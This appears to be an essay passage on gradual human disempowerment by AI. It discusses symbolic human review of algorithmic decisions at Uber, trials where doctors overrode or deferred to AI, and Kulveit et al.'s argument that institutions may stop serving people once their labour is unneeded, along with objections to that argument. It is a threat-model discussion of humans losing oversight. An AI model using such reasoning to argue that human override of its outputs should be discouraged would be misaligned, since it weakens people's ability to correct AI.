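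The right to overrule may also mean little in practice. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement was not much more than symbolic. A reviewer who has a few minutes per case and no other source of information will usually agree with the computer.

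Medical experiments have tested how people use the right to overrule AI. Sánchez reports that doctors reading scans became much less accurate when AI's suggestions were wrong, though they were free to ignore them. Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In a randomised trial of difficult diagnoses, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would have done better by deferring to the model more often.

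That trial suggests how direction could pass to AI without anyone seizing it. If a hospital learns that its doctors make a system less accurate when they interfere, it has good reason to discourage interference. The doctors then get less practice and become worse at spotting when the system is wrong. Each step may be sensible, and the doctor still signs the form at the end. The warehouse and Uber cases didn't involve this process, because the workers never had the authority to begin with.

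### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the most general argument that people could lose control this way. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, buy things and make demands, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate if treated badly enough.

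If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose one of their main reasons to look after people. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one that relies on income tax, much as some oil-rich states can today. These problems could reinforce each other, since people with less money have less political influence, and politicians who need them less are slower to protect their incomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worst outcome of this scenario, in which people without paid work can't afford what they need to survive.

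This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues say that it could also happen without any single dramatic advance in AI, and that preventing it would take international coordination and extensive regulation.

One objection is that people might own the AI. If everyone held shares in AI companies, they could all live well without working, as a retired person with a pension fund does. This is a good objection for the early stages, when courts and elections work normally and voters could insist on a share. But ownership depends on a legal system that enforces it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that such institutions may stop protecting people.

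A related objection is that democracies already support many people whose work they don't need, including children, pensioners and the seriously ill. This shows that usefulness isn't the only reason institutions look after people. But most of those people have relatives who work and vote. No country has had to support nearly all its citizens without needing their labour, so nobody knows whether the support would continue in that case.

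*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The criticism is fair, because a financial crisis, a war or a popular revolt could interrupt the process, and people who are losing their jobs are likely to resist. But the scenario could still occur despite interruptions if AI eventually became a cheap enough substitute for most labour and governments didn't respond adequately in the meantime.

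If AI does become a substitute for most human labour, people won't be in the position of mitochondria, which the cell keeps because it needs them. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence because they are no longer needed. Rainey described the possible human role in a merger as "essential but subordinate", but workers whom machines have replaced aren't essential.

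Signs that AI firms couldn't run without human staff would fit the organelle claim and count against gradual disempowerment, at least for as long as the staff were needed. Signs that firms were thriving with hardly any staff would do the reverse. The first situation could turn into the second if AI relied on people at first and later replaced them.

Biology has a precedent for that sequence too. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides exilis*, a rare complex cell without mitochondria, seem to have acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's remaining essential work before they lost the organelle.
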